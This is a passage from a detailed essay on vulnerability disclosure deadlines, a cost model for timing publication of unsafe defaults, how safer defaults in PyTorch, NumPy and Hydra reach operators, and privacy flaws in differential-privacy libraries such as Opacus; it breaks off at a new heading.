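Project Zero's public list gives an idea of how hard the new deadlines are to meet. On 3 November 2026 it contained 57 closed reports from that year. Vendors had fixed 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. The ten reports about the open-source projects FreeType, libheif and the Linux kernel took at most 31 days. But these counts leave out reports that were still open, including six past their deadline. The vendors were also working to a 90-day limit, and some could probably have gone faster.

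### Anthropic's new timelines

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened the deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with reports sent from 1 January 2027. The company previously allowed 90 days for every flaw, which its *Project Glasswing* (2026) described in May as the industry's longstanding convention. Anthropic now considers that convention outdated because it was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two people rarely found the same flaw.

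Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. It then generally waits until 30 days after the patch, down from 45, to publish full technical details. Project Zero considers this kind of wait meaningless, and for open-source libraries it has the better argument, because anyone can read the fix. The wait may still slow attackers who would rather copy a finished demonstration than work one out, even with AI to help them.

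The two organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores it because the damage a flaw could do doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic sets its deadline by severity and generally accepts the maintainers' rating if they disagree with its own. Maintainers may dispute the severity of an unsafe default, but the rating changes the deadline by only 15 days.

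It is unclear how often maintainers will manage to fix a flaw within 30 days. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by its Mythos Preview model took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the average leaves out the slowest cases because it covers only finished patches. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had also not kept strictly to its old deadline. When it announced the new one, it admitted that some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

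### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws in other people's software, but sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainers' explicit consent. It announced this approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), where it said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. Project Zero and Anthropic have since looked at the same trend and decided to allow less time.

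OpenAI can publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it cannot reach the maintainers, or if they seem unlikely to take appropriate action. The last exception could cover many disputed defaults. OpenAI decides when it applies, so maintainers cannot know in advance how much time they have. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that in October 2026 OpenAI set out a five-stage plan, based on the PHP case, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

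When OpenAI finds a flaw, its staff also check whether the company uses the affected software and, if so, involve the relevant teams. Project Zero, by contrast, normally doesn't share its reports with the rest of Google. OpenAI's practice is understandable because it protects the company's own users, but other operators don't get this head start, and without a deadline they could wait a long time.

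| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a fix | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| Further wait after a fix | None | About 30 days for full technical details | By agreement |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
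| Extensions | Rare exceptions | 14 days for maintainers who are making progress | No deadline to extend |
| No reply from maintainers | Deadline still applies | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | May publish or tell a coordinator |

### Deadlines for flaws that many projects share

Of these policies, only Anthropic's has a clause for class-level flaws. If a finding reflects "an ecosystem-wide pattern affecting many projects at once", Anthropic aims to notify those affected and to give every maintainer the information and support they need before publication. Such a pattern is one of several grounds for departing from the normal deadlines, and the clause has no time limit of its own.

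Taken literally, this clause could postpone publication forever. Nobody can list every project that contains a common pattern, and research code such as Sarathi-Serve may have no one left to respond. The clause would work better if Anthropic contacted every active project it could find and gave them all the same final date. Anthropic also allows more time for flaws that require changing a specification, which would include many protocol design mistakes.

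Project Zero has moved in the opposite direction and dropped its separate rule for variants. Each report now seems to have its own 90 days, which can cause trouble if a reporter finds one flaw in several projects. If they report it to one project and then to another 60 days later, the details of the first report come out while the second project still has 60 days left. Reporting to all known projects on the same day avoids this, but delays the reports while the reporter searches for affected projects.

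When a vendor refuses to fix an unsafe default, publishing immediately looks better than waiting for the deadline, as the Ray case suggests. Project Zero used to do this for any flaw a vendor declined to fix, and it included its own assessment of the vendor's response. This is fair, because developers who see no security problem have little reason to ask for secrecy. Refusal is not among the exceptions that Silvanovich lists, so such reports may now stay private until the deadline unless the vendor requests publication.

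### A simple model of the timing

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a reporter can publish an unsafe default today, or wait T days and publish it together with a fix. Four quantities matter:

- T is the number of days until the fix.
- r is the average chance, over those T days, that attackers already know about the flaw.
- D₀ is the mean number of days from publication until an installation is safe, if publication comes before the fix.
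- D₁ is the same number if publication comes with the fix.

Assume that once attackers know about the flaw, they attack each unprotected installation at the same rate, however they learned of it. If there are N installations, the rate is a attacks per day and each attack does harm h, the expected harm is:

- publishing today: N × a × h × D₀
- waiting for the fix: N × a × h × (r × T + D₁)

Waiting is better if it leads to less harm. N, a and h appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves:

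**r × T < D₀ − D₁**

The left side is the expected number of days on which attackers exploit the flaw while the reporter keeps quiet. The right side is how many days of exposure a ready-made fix prevents after publication. The number of installations cancels out in this model, so reporters of class-level flaws, who rarely know it, don't need it. Harm per attack also cancels out, which supports Project Zero's decision to ignore severity.

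If attackers probably don't know about a flaw and operators can't easily avoid it by themselves, the values might be r = 0.1, T = 90, D₀ = 200 and D₁ = 60. Then r × T is 9 and D₀ − D₁ is 140, so the reporter should wait. If attackers very probably know about a default and users can change it themselves, r might be 0.9 and D₀ might be 80. With T and D₁ unchanged, r × T is 81 and D₀ − D₁ is 20, so the reporter should publish.

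These examples differ in two ways, and it takes both to change the answer:

| | Users need the fix (D₀ = 200) | Users can change the setting (D₀ = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers probably don't know (r = 0.1) | 9 < 140: wait | 9 < 20: wait |
| Attackers probably know (r = 0.9) | 81 < 140: wait | 81 > 20: publish |

An r of 0.1 roughly matches the old evidence on rediscovery. In the 2017 estimate for Android, the chance that somebody else had found a flaw reached 20% after 90 days. If that chance rises steadily, it averages about 10% over the period. An r of 0.9 might suit a default whose danger is plain from the documentation. Nobody has measured r for AI libraries since language models became good at finding flaws.

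The figure of 200 days assumes that early publication makes people install the fix later. If the reporter waits, an average installation is safe after 150 days: 90 until the fix is released and 60 more until someone installs it. Early publication could lengthen this if operators read a warning, find that they can do nothing and then overlook the later release. The reporter should still wait even if early publication made no difference to when people installed the fix, since D₀ would then be 150 and the comparison would be 9 with 90.

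The formula is easier to interpret with one more quantity. Let G be the average number of days by which early publication brings protection forward, so that D₀ = T + D₁ − G. Waiting is then better if:

**G < (1 − r) × T**

The right side is the number of days attackers would have remained unaware of the vulnerability without early publication, and G is the benefit to operators of publishing early. In the example where the reporter should publish, operators are safe 70 days sooner, while attackers learn of the vulnerability only 9 days sooner. If operators can do nothing before the fix and publication doesn't hurry the maintainers, G is zero, so waiting is better unless attackers certainly know already.

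### Where the model fails

The assumption of equal attack rates is doubtful, because many more attackers usually learn of a flaw once it is published. If attacks were a tenth as frequent before publication as afterwards, the 81 in the example that favoured publishing would fall to about 8. That is less than 20, so the reporter should wait. In that example, waiting becomes the better choice once early attacks are less than about a quarter as frequent as later ones. But attackers who keep a flaw to themselves may choose their victims carefully and do more harm with each attack.

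The number of installations no longer cancels out exactly if attackers prefer large targets. They may search widely installed libraries harder, which raises r for those libraries. They may also concentrate on the largest operators, in which case a simple average over installations gives the wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of installations are large clusters, which receive 90% of the attacks. Their operators would be safe 20 days after an early warning, or 10 days after publication with a fix. Everyone else waits for the fix, and would be safe 150 days after an early warning or 60 days after publication with a fix. Averaged over installations, D₀ is 137 and D₁ is 55, a difference of 82. Weighted by where the attacks fall, they are 33 and 15, a difference of 18. If T is 90 and r is 0.5, r × T is 45, so waiting is better by the simple average and publishing is better by the weighted one. A reporter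 may therefore need to know who the large operators are and how quickly they react, even if the total number of installations doesn't matter.

Whether to wait also depends on how long a fix would take. With r = 0.9, D₀ = 80 and D₁ = 60, waiting is better if the maintainers can produce a fix within about 22 days and nothing else changes. In reality, a faster fix would also lower D₀, because people who rely on the fix would get it sooner, so the limit would be somewhat shorter. A brief private notice can still make sense for a default that attackers probably know about, as long as the maintainers are willing to act. If they refuse, T keeps growing, and r × T eventually exceeds any benefit from waiting.

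The model also treats publication as all or nothing. With an unsafe default, most of G comes from telling operators which setting to change. A proof of concept adds little to G, because operators can change the setting without one, but it may raise the attack rate. That is a good reason to publish the setting early and hold back the proof of concept, even though a capable attacker can reconstruct it.

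### When does disclosure help defenders?

The two sides of the formula closely match an older theory. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire asked why experts on open-source software favour openness while the military favours secrecy. His article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts situations by how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Publishing the location of land mines helps the enemy a great deal and teaches the army almost nothing. Swire thinks publishing source code helps defenders more than attackers, because software flaws are hard to hide anyway and programmers can fix those they learn about.

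Swire also distinguished first attacks from repeated ones. A hidden defence works best against someone who has never encountered it. Attackers can run a copy of an open-source library on their own computers as often as they like, and what they learn applies to every installation with the same default.

In the terms of the model, Swire's land mines have an r and a G near zero, so secrecy is better. His open-source case has an r near one, so publication tells attackers almost nothing new, and even a small benefit to defenders justifies it. Swire recognized that this is a strong assumption and compared it to the theory that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. On Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack objected that information about flaws moves through separate public, restricted and underground markets. He argued that openness only requires attackers to know enough,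 not everything. The objection is useful because a flaw can be known to a few buyers on an underground market and still be new to everybody else.

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the two effects into smaller parts. Their "counterfactual possession", the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, is essentially r. On the defenders' side, they ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The answers affect T, D₀ and D₁.

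They exclude a reason that reporters often give for publishing, which is that somebody else will publish soon anyway. If everyone reasoned like that, nobody would ever hold anything back, so they advise asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. The companies that broke embargoes by a few hours would have trouble justifying it by that standard. Under this approach, r should cover what attackers are likely to know, but not what a competitor might be about to post.

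Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system.

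An unsafe default in an AI library falls somewhere between these cases. Changing the default may take a single line of code, but the new default can stop people from loading models they need, and somebody has to update each installation. The difficulty of distributing a fix is also the part of the calculation with the poorest data. Project Zero's list has a column for the date each fix was first known to have reached a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

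## How does a safer default reach the people who run the software?

Unlike an ordinary bug fix, changing a default removes behaviour that people depend on, often without knowing it. A change that protects a laboratory from strangers' files can also stop it from opening its own. Maintainers therefore usually add the safe behaviour as an option first, then warn users who haven't chosen either way, and only later make the safe option the default. Operators who don't turn it on themselves stay unprotected until they install the release with the new default.

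### PyTorch's change

PyTorch already offered its safe loading mode as an option before July 2024, when version 2.4 began warning users who left the option unset. That November, PyTorch's developers made safe loading the default in their nightly test versions, and the change reached ordinary users with version 2.6 in January 2025. The release announcement called it both a security improvement and a change that breaks compatibility.

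The developers had explained how the change would affect existing files. Files that hold only plain weights would load as before. PyTorch advises against saving whole model objects, and files that hold them would fail to load unless the user switched the safe mode off. For files with NumPy arrays or other extra objects, users could keep the safe mode on and permit the necessary classes one at a time. The developers also recommended TorchFix, a tool for finding loading calls that don't specify a mode.

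Some downstream developers restored the old behaviour. vviitani-amd added weights_only=False to the loading calls in a Meta research library to keep them working. zhengruifeng (2025) made the same edit in Apache Spark in September, seven months after PyTorch 2.6 came out. A reviewer asked whether it was necessary and quoted PyTorch's warning never to load untrusted checkpoints that way. zhengruifeng pointed out that False had been the default before 2.6, and the edit went into Spark 4.1.0.

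PyTorch's error message may encourage this. ahmetozer27 reproduced it in *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, which proposed a similar edit to another project. The message tells users to continue only if they trust the file, then gives them two options. They can load the file again with weights_only=False, which "will likely succeed", or follow a guide to loading it in the safe mode. Somebody in a hurry will probably choose the first. The name "weights_only=False" also gives no warning to the next person who reads the code.

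Someone proposed that PyPOTS, a library for analysing time series with missing values, use the safe mode by default and let users turn it off only with a more clearly named option, allow_untrusted=True, which would also log a warning. They also pointed out that PyPOTS accepts PyTorch versions as old as 1.10, so some of its users still get the unsafe default. A downstream library can solve this by choosing the safe mode itself. In 2026, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* did this for two scripts in ONNX Runtime, a program for running AI models.

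### Flaws in the safe mode

On 18 April 2025, a flaw in PyTorch's safe mode, weights_only=True, received a CVE record. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a model file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with this mode on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the reporter noted that PyTorch's security page had presented the mode as safe, so people were using it to protect themselves. CERT/CC had recommended the same setting to Lightning users 15 days before the CVE record appeared.

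PyTorch 2.6.0 changed the default and fixed this flaw, so people who had upgraded were safe before the record appeared. People who had switched on the safe mode in response to the earlier warnings but kept their old version were still vulnerable.

PyTorch's developers documented the mode's limitations in October 2025, as the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows. A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026, and version 2.10.0 fixes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* attributes the flaw to missing checks on the instructions in a file and on how much data it really contained. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code.

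The safe mode is still much better than the old default, which lets a file run code even when PyTorch works as designed. But an advisory that recommends a setting should also list the versions in which the setting works.

### NumPy's faster change

NumPy made a similar change in 2019. Its numpy.load function, which reads saved arrays of data, had also accepted pickle by default. The flaw's record, OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019), dates from 16 January 2019 and is still marked as disputed.

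In the NumPy project's public discussion, one participant suggested adding a prominent warning and changing the default one or two releases later, because a sudden change would annoy scientists who only shared data within their own laboratory. Another did not mind changing the default, but thought it wrong to call documented behaviour a vulnerability. A third explained that this distinction no longer mattered to Linux distributions (organisations that package software for others to install), because once a flaw has a CVE number they have to show customers that they are doing something about it.

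Some distributions changed the default themselves. openSUSE's *File CVE-2019-6446_numpy_load.patch of Package python-numpy.9678* turns pickle off for users who haven't chosen a setting. Its developers also meant to warn those users, but their code creates the warning without displaying it. CentOS added the safer default to the older NumPy 1.14.3.

The NumPy maintainers dropped the slow schedule and changed the default in version 1.16.3, a bug-fix release from April 2019, three months after the CVE record. In the release notes, they called the change "backwards incompatible" and said it was a response to the CVE.

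NumPy's safer default helped some downstream projects immediately. A user had asked the developers of Chainer, a deep-learning library, to turn pickle off when loading NumPy files. By 22 April, someone had replied that NumPy now did this by default.

Other projects stopped working. *Fix tf.keras.dataset.mnist/reuters np v1.16.3* (Tang, 2019) switched pickle back on in the TensorFlow code that loads MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This was fairly safe, because the code specifies the hash of the file it expects and so can detect a substitute. A teaching example at Florida State University is a worse model to copy, because it temporarily replaces numpy.load with a version that always accepts pickle in order to load a set of film reviews. Its author wrote in a comment, "I was getting an error about loading data, and found this fix."

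NumPy switched to a safe default within three months of the CVE record, while PyTorch warned users for about six months before changing its default. Developers worked around both changes, so a long warning period doesn't prevent workarounds. It does give careful teams time to convert their files, which matters more for PyTorch because people use its files to store whole models.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

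Hydra, the configuration tool behind the flaws in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok, was harder to repair because its "instantiate" function exists to run whatever a configuration names. Its maintainers first wrote a list of forbidden functions. Unit 42 found the list easy to evade because it blocked functions only by exact name, and Python often makes the same function available under several names. As of January 2026, no Hydra release had included the list.

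Hydra version 1.3.4 later brought this kind of blocking to users. Hydra got its own CVE number on 21 August 2026, 16 months after Palo Alto Networks notified the affected projects. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) describes the flaw as "fixed in version 1.3.4", but Hydra's *Execution whitelist* warns users of version 1.3 that its list "must not be relied on as a security boundary". An operator who sees only the CVE record could wrongly conclude that 1.3.4 makes it safe to load a stranger's configuration.

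Hydra 1.4, which was still a release candidate (a near-final test version) in November 2026, lets developers list the functions that a configuration may use. They have to put the list in their own code, because a configuration that could edit the list could permit any function. If there is no list, version 1.4 issues a warning and uses the forbidden list instead. Version 1.5 will require developers to either provide a permitted list or switch off the checks with an option named UNSAFE_DISABLE_EXECUTION_CHECKS. This name is easy to search for and much better than "weights_only=False".

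Upgrading to 1.4 will take more work than writing a list. According to Hydra's *Current breaking changes*, 1.4 requires Python 3.10 or newer and removes many older features. A team that wants only the security improvement will have to adapt to these changes too.

A permitted list is stronger than a forbidden one because mistakenly leaving something off it does less harm. If a harmless function is missing from a permitted list, the user sees an error and can ask for the function to be added, whereas a dangerous function missing from a forbidden list lets attackers in, perhaps without anyone noticing. A forbidden list also goes out of date whenever somebody installs another package that contains dangerous functions.

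All three downstream libraries chose allowlists. NeMo first compares every name in the configuration, including nested parts, with a list of approved packages. An approved package may have imported a dangerous function from elsewhere, making it available under the package's name, so NeMo also looks up the object behind each name and checks its class and the module it originally came from. Uni2TS permits only listed modules, and FlexTok permits only listed classes. FlexTok's developers also changed their documentation to warn that text stored in a model file can run as code.

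Permitted lists can still allow too much. As Hydra's maintainers point out, approving a function means trusting everything it can do with the values a configuration gives it. If an approved function can start other programs, a configuration can use it to start them. PyTorch's safe mode also uses a permitted list, but its second flaw was in the code that reads the file, which a list of approved classes can't protect.

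### From a release to an operator

Maintainers usually publish a corrected version on a package index, such as PyPI for Python, and write an advisory. Vulnerability databases such as OSV turn the advisory into a machine-readable record that lists the package and its affected versions. An operator's dependency scanner compares these records with the packages in the operator's software and raises an alert if any match. Someone then has to test and install the new version.

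The safer default in Uni2TS took a long time to reach users. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), Salesforce issued the fix on 31 July 2025 but did not reserve a CVE number until 7 January 2026. The CVE record came out two days later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-557* (2026) shows that the flaw entered the Python community's advisory database only on 29 June 2026. A scanner that relied on that database alone would have missed the flaw for almost 11 months after the fix. GitLab's advisory tells users to upgrade to version 2.0.0.

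A vulnerability record can be published promptly and still explain little. NeMo's appeared in August 2025, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) classifies the flaw as path traversal and doesn't mention Hydra. heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software* criticized NVIDIA's bulletins that month for describing what attackers could do without giving details of the flaws. NeMo's users had enough information to upgrade, but the developers of other libraries that used Hydra had no reason to think the record concerned them until Unit 42 published its explanation five months later.

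Many operators hear about a flaw from an organisation between them and the maintainers. Red Hat opened a ticket for the Hydra flaw on the day its CVE record appeared, though Red Hat's *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (2026) was still marked "new" three days later. Ultralytics' *Community Notice* passed the 2025 PyTorch warning on to users of the company's image-recognition software. NSCC's *Security Notice* told users of Singapore's national supercomputing centre to upgrade NeMo by 8 October 2025 because of further flaws. A computing centre can write to its users by name and set a deadline, which the maintainers of an open-source library can't do.

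### Where a fix gets stuck

Developers often pin their dependencies, which means specifying exact versions so that the software behaves the same way everywhere. Researchers have good reason to do this, because a new version of PyTorch might change their results. But a project with a pinned version doesn't get a new default until somebody edits the pin.

Linux distributions do something similar for all their users. In November 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases, bookworm and trixie, as still vulnerable to the second safe-mode flaw. An operator who had installed every update for those releases would still have had the flaw. Debian's developers considered the problem minor and did not plan a separate security advisory, though OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), last updated the day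 after the flaw became public, listed two Ubuntu releases as needing evaluation. Debian issued a long-term support update for the first safe-mode flaw in December 2025, more than seven months after the CVE record, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025).

To support older versions, developers usually keep a separate branch of the code for each one and copy security fixes into it (called backporting), as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes. Sometimes the maintainers fix the main branch, where they do new work, but forget the branch that users' releases come from. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security calls this a "backport gap".

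Nisimi explained why security backports go missing in an interview that Bressers (2026) published as *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Maintainers usually know that they are fixing a vulnerability, and the public code change often includes the advisory's number, which makes a missing backport easy to find. Small teams may have no automatic backporting process, or may forget to use the one they have. Nisimi, who works for a company that sells security products, said that his scans had found thousands of missing backports. His figure is rough and covers open-source software in general. Missing backports are dangerous whatever their number, because attackers can read the fix while operators have no corrected release to install.

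Scanners mostly look for packages by name, so a file copied from vLLM into another project doesn't show up as vLLM, and the people who run the copy get no alert when the original is fixed. The same can happen with an abandoned fork that has a new name.

Scanners that rely on CVE records will probably also miss FlexTok's flaw, for which Unit 42 lists no CVE number. Even when a flaw has a record, the package name in it may be wrong. OSV has one record of PyTorch's second safe-mode flaw under "pytorch" and another under "torch", the name people use to install it from PyPI. A scanner that had only the "pytorch" record would look for the wrong package.

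Scanners can also flag software that has already been fixed. CentOS's NumPy 1.14.3 has the safer default, but a scanner that relies only on NumPy's version numbers would still report it as vulnerable. One scanner, Nexus IQ, kept flagging NumPy after the fix, apparently because the CVE record linked to a GitHub discussion that was still open. A user had to ask the maintainers to close it. Operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore real warnings.

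### What to share when there is no fix

People can share a safe setting before a corrected version exists. In 2019, while NumPy's maintainers were working on the new default, Snyk told users to pass `allow_pickle=False` whenever they loaded data from an untrusted source. This required no new software, but each developer had to find every call that needed the setting.

A code-checking rule can do that searching. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* describes 11 public rules for Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns in source code. The rules cover the loading functions in NumPy, PyTorch and pandas, a library for working with tables of data. They also cover PyTorch functions that send pickled objects between machines. A developer might not realise that these functions use pickle. The NumPy rule looks for both "True" and positive numbers, because either will switch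 pickle on.

A rule finds places to check, but somebody still has to decide whether a stranger could supply the file. Rules also need updating when a default changes. A call that doesn't set allow_pickle is dangerous in old versions of NumPy and safe in new ones, so a rule that flags only allow_pickle=True will miss the danger for anyone with an old version.

Operators can also limit the damage from outside the program. A firewall that keeps strangers away from a Ray dashboard or an inference server works even if the maintainers never change anything. A team can load model files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems, also recommends comparing a file's hash with one from the model's author to check that the file is genuine without opening it. This detects a replaced file, but it doesn't help if the author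 is the attacker.

Moving to a safer file format, such as safetensors, removes the need for pickle. Somebody has to open the old file once to convert it, preferably on an isolated machine, and should then delete it so that nobody loads it by mistake. The program that reads the new format must also not run the file's metadata as code, a mistake found in FlexTok.

### A model advisory

Kedro's *GHSA-9cqf-439c-j96r* (2026), an advisory for a tool that organises data-processing code, is a good example. It identifies the corrected version, lists four steps for users who cannot upgrade, and states that these steps reduce the risk without removing it. An advisory for an unsafe default also needs to explain what the new default will break.

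The following advisory is for Quillnet, an invented library that loads models with PyTorch:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Quillnet can run code hidden in a model file when it loads the file |
| Package | "quillnet" on PyPI. The maintainers have requested a CVE number. |
| Affected versions | All versions before 2.9.4, and versions 3.0.0 to 3.1.6. Projects that have copied Quillnet's loader.py may have the same flaw. |
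| Who is at risk | Anyone who loads a model file that a stranger could have written or replaced |
| Cause | Unless the caller sets safe=True, load_model() opens pickle files without restricting what they can run. |
| Fix | Upgrade to 3.2.0, or to 2.9.4 if you need version 2. Both turn on the safe mode by default. Also upgrade PyTorch to 2.10.0 or later, because earlier versions have known flaws in the safe mode. |
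| If you can't upgrade | Set safe=True in every call, and load doubtful files only on an isolated machine. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. |
| What will stop working | Models that contain custom classes will cause an error. Check that you trust the class, then add it to the permitted list. Don't set safe=False just to make the error go away. |
| How to check your code | Run the attached Semgrep rule. It finds calls that turn the safe mode off or leave it unset. |
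| Known attacks | The maintainers have received no reports of attacks. They have not searched for exposed systems. |

Quillnet's maintainers have backported the fix to version 2 so that people who can't move to version 3 can still install it. The advisory gives the exact package name for scanners, and mentions loader.py because a scanner wouldn't recognise a copy of that file. The maintainers also say in the advisory how little they know about attacks.

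### How many people use the safer options?

In the largest study of everyday code, NVIDIA's AI Red Team examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run between April 2020 and August 2023 on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The team found almost 5,000 direct imports of pickle, compared with nine of ONNX, a safer format for storing models. It also found more than 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through pandas, NumPy or joblib, a tool for saving Python objects.

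These figures show that researchers who needed to save something rarely used ONNX. They don't mean that most notebooks used pickle, since even the larger figure works out to about one pickle load for every 78 files. Many of those files were also successive versions of the same work.

NumPy had turned pickle off by default a year before the earliest of this code ran, so anyone with an up-to-date version had to turn it back on explicitly. One user did so in a loop that opened each file with allow_pickle=True. The new default protected only people who left the setting alone, so anyone who copied the unsafe setting from an old example was still exposed.

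Kaggle runs its users' code in temporary, isolated environments, so carelessness does less harm there than on a company's network. NVIDIA's team found no notebook that loaded a model from a source an attacker could easily hijack. But when it examined more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub, it found the same range of problems.

The more recent counts on Hugging Face, by Kellas and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, suggest that new models mostly use safer formats. But a changed default has to handle old pickle models for as long as people download them.

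Such counts also depend on what researchers consider safe. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 model repositories in March 2024. They classified every format they studied except safetensors as unsafe. They included ONNX, which NVIDIA recommends, because an attacker can hide code in an ONNX file's descriptive text. But that code runs only if another program extracts and runs it, so the danger is much smaller than with pickle. Grouping the two formats together makes adoption of safer formats look lower than it is.

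There is less good evidence about how quickly operators install fixes. Orca Security, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, reported in 2026 that 81% of organisations using AI packages had at least one with a known vulnerability, up from 62% in 2024, and that 99.9% of AI vulnerabilities with an available fix remained unpatched. The 99.9% figure is hard to interpret, because a scan finds flaws that are still present and can easily miss those operators have already removed. The 81% figure is more believable, though it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities an attacker could reach.

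Upgrading very quickly is also risky, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular packages, and people who install new versions immediately are the most likely to get one. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations used third-party libraries within a day of their release. An operator can reasonably wait a few days before installing a routine release. If the current version has an unsafe default, they can often change the setting while they wait.

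## What if the flaw lies in the learning method and not in the code?

Some defaults weaken a model during training, even though the code may do exactly what its documentation describes. The trained model may be easier to attack or less private than its owner believes. Changing the library doesn't fix models that have already been trained, whereas a safer loading default protects operators as soon as they install it.

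Two of the best-documented cases concern differential privacy, a way of training models on personal data that limits how much anyone can learn from the trained model about whether a particular person's record was used. Researchers usually write this limit as ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare failures, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

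The standard method, DP-SGD, works in rounds. In each round, the program picks a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model. It shrinks any change above a set size, sums the changes, and adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. It then updates the model with the noisy total. Meta's Opacus library does this for PyTorch models.

### Noise that an attacker can reproduce

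Computers usually produce random numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can produce the same numbers. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but somebody who can reproduce the noise in DP-SGD can also subtract it.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) compares how popular AI libraries generate random numbers. Opacus offers a cryptographically secure generator, whose output an attacker cannot feasibly predict, but leaves it off by default because it is slower. The Opacus developers recommend switching it on for the final training. Even users who know this may struggle to do so, because the generator comes from a package that nobody has updated since 2021 and that takes extra effort to use with newer versions of Opacus and PyTorch.

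TensorFlow Privacy, a similar library, had no secure random number generator for DP-SGD. For another of its methods, it took the seed from the system clock by default. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model on data from many participants, relies on that method. If an attacker can work out the server's start time to within ten seconds, the clock's precision leaves about ten million possible seeds, and a computer can try them all.

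The remedy is to use a secure generator for the noise. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that substitutes one while the program runs. The substitution made private training of a small image model 16.5% slower. They also ran an existing privacy-auditing tool on Opacus, and it reported about as many violations with the secure generator as without it, so an operator who relied on that tool would not notice the problem.

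The researchers say in a single sentence that they informed developers in advance. That sentence includes no dates or replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone agreed to change a default.

### A divisor that depends on private data

By default, Opacus averages the noisy total before it updates the model, using a divisor calculated from the number of records. Under the definition of privacy that its method assumes, the number of records is private, so the divisor can reveal information about the data, which a fixed number would not.

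If each of N records has a probability q of entering a batch, the expected batch size is N × q. Dividing by it also scales down the noise. Adding one record changes the divisor to (N + 1) × q, which multiplies the noise by N/(N + 1). For 999 records, that makes the noise 0.1% smaller. This difference is undetectable in a single number, but every parameter of the model gets its own noise, and a million slightly smaller values are much easier to recognise than one. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the real guarantee can therefore be weaker than the reported one, especially for large models trained on few records.

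Tudor Cebere had raised the problem with Opacus's maintainers in a public GitHub issue in 2023. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Many were coding mistakes, but the 13 also included the Opacus default, still unpatched after more than two years. According to Wang and colleagues, Cebere's audit measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where Opacus reported about 1.2. That raises the permitted factor from roughly 3 to 12.

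The researchers disagree about large datasets. Cebere's team found Opacus's figure accurate for them, but Wang's team objects that those tests covered only models with few parameters. Wang's team used datasets of only a handful of records in its own experiments, because larger tests required too much computation, so its argument about realistic datasets rests on mathematics. Recent versions of Opacus also round the expected batch size down to a whole number. One extra record then matters only if it raises the rounded result, which happens for one dataset size in 200 when q is 0.5%. A privacy guarantee has to hold for those sizes too, but this flaw probably wouldn't affect most users.

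The maintainers could fix the problem by dividing by a number that the user chooses without looking at the data, or by declaring the size of the dataset public and calculating the guarantee on that basis. Cebere and colleagues recommend that every privacy library state which definition it uses.

### Models that memorise or hide things

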